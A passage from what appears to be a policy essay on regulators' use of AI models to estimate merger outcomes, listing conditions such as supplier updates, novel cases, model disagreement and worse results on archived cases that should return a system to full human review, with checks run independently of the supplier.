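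### What should restore full review

Utah's general rules return a system to full human review after a critical failure or a severe harm to a patient. A court or regulator can't rely on that trigger, because an inaccurate what-if estimate rarely causes a visible failure. It needs conditions that officials can check without knowing the true answer:

- The supplier changes the model, its search sources or its instructions, and the change falls outside what the institution has validated.
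- The case differs from those in the record, for example because the merger would create a monopoly.
- Independent models disagree by more than an amount set in advance, or lead to different decisions.
- The system does clearly worse on archived cases with known outcomes.
- The share of cases that the system defers to people changes sharply.

Someone other than the supplier should run these checks, as bank regulators have long advised for other models. After an update, the agency can run the archived cases first and shorten the period of full review if the new version does well on them. The agency should return a system to the first stage when using it on a type of merger it has never analysed, however good its record on other mergers.
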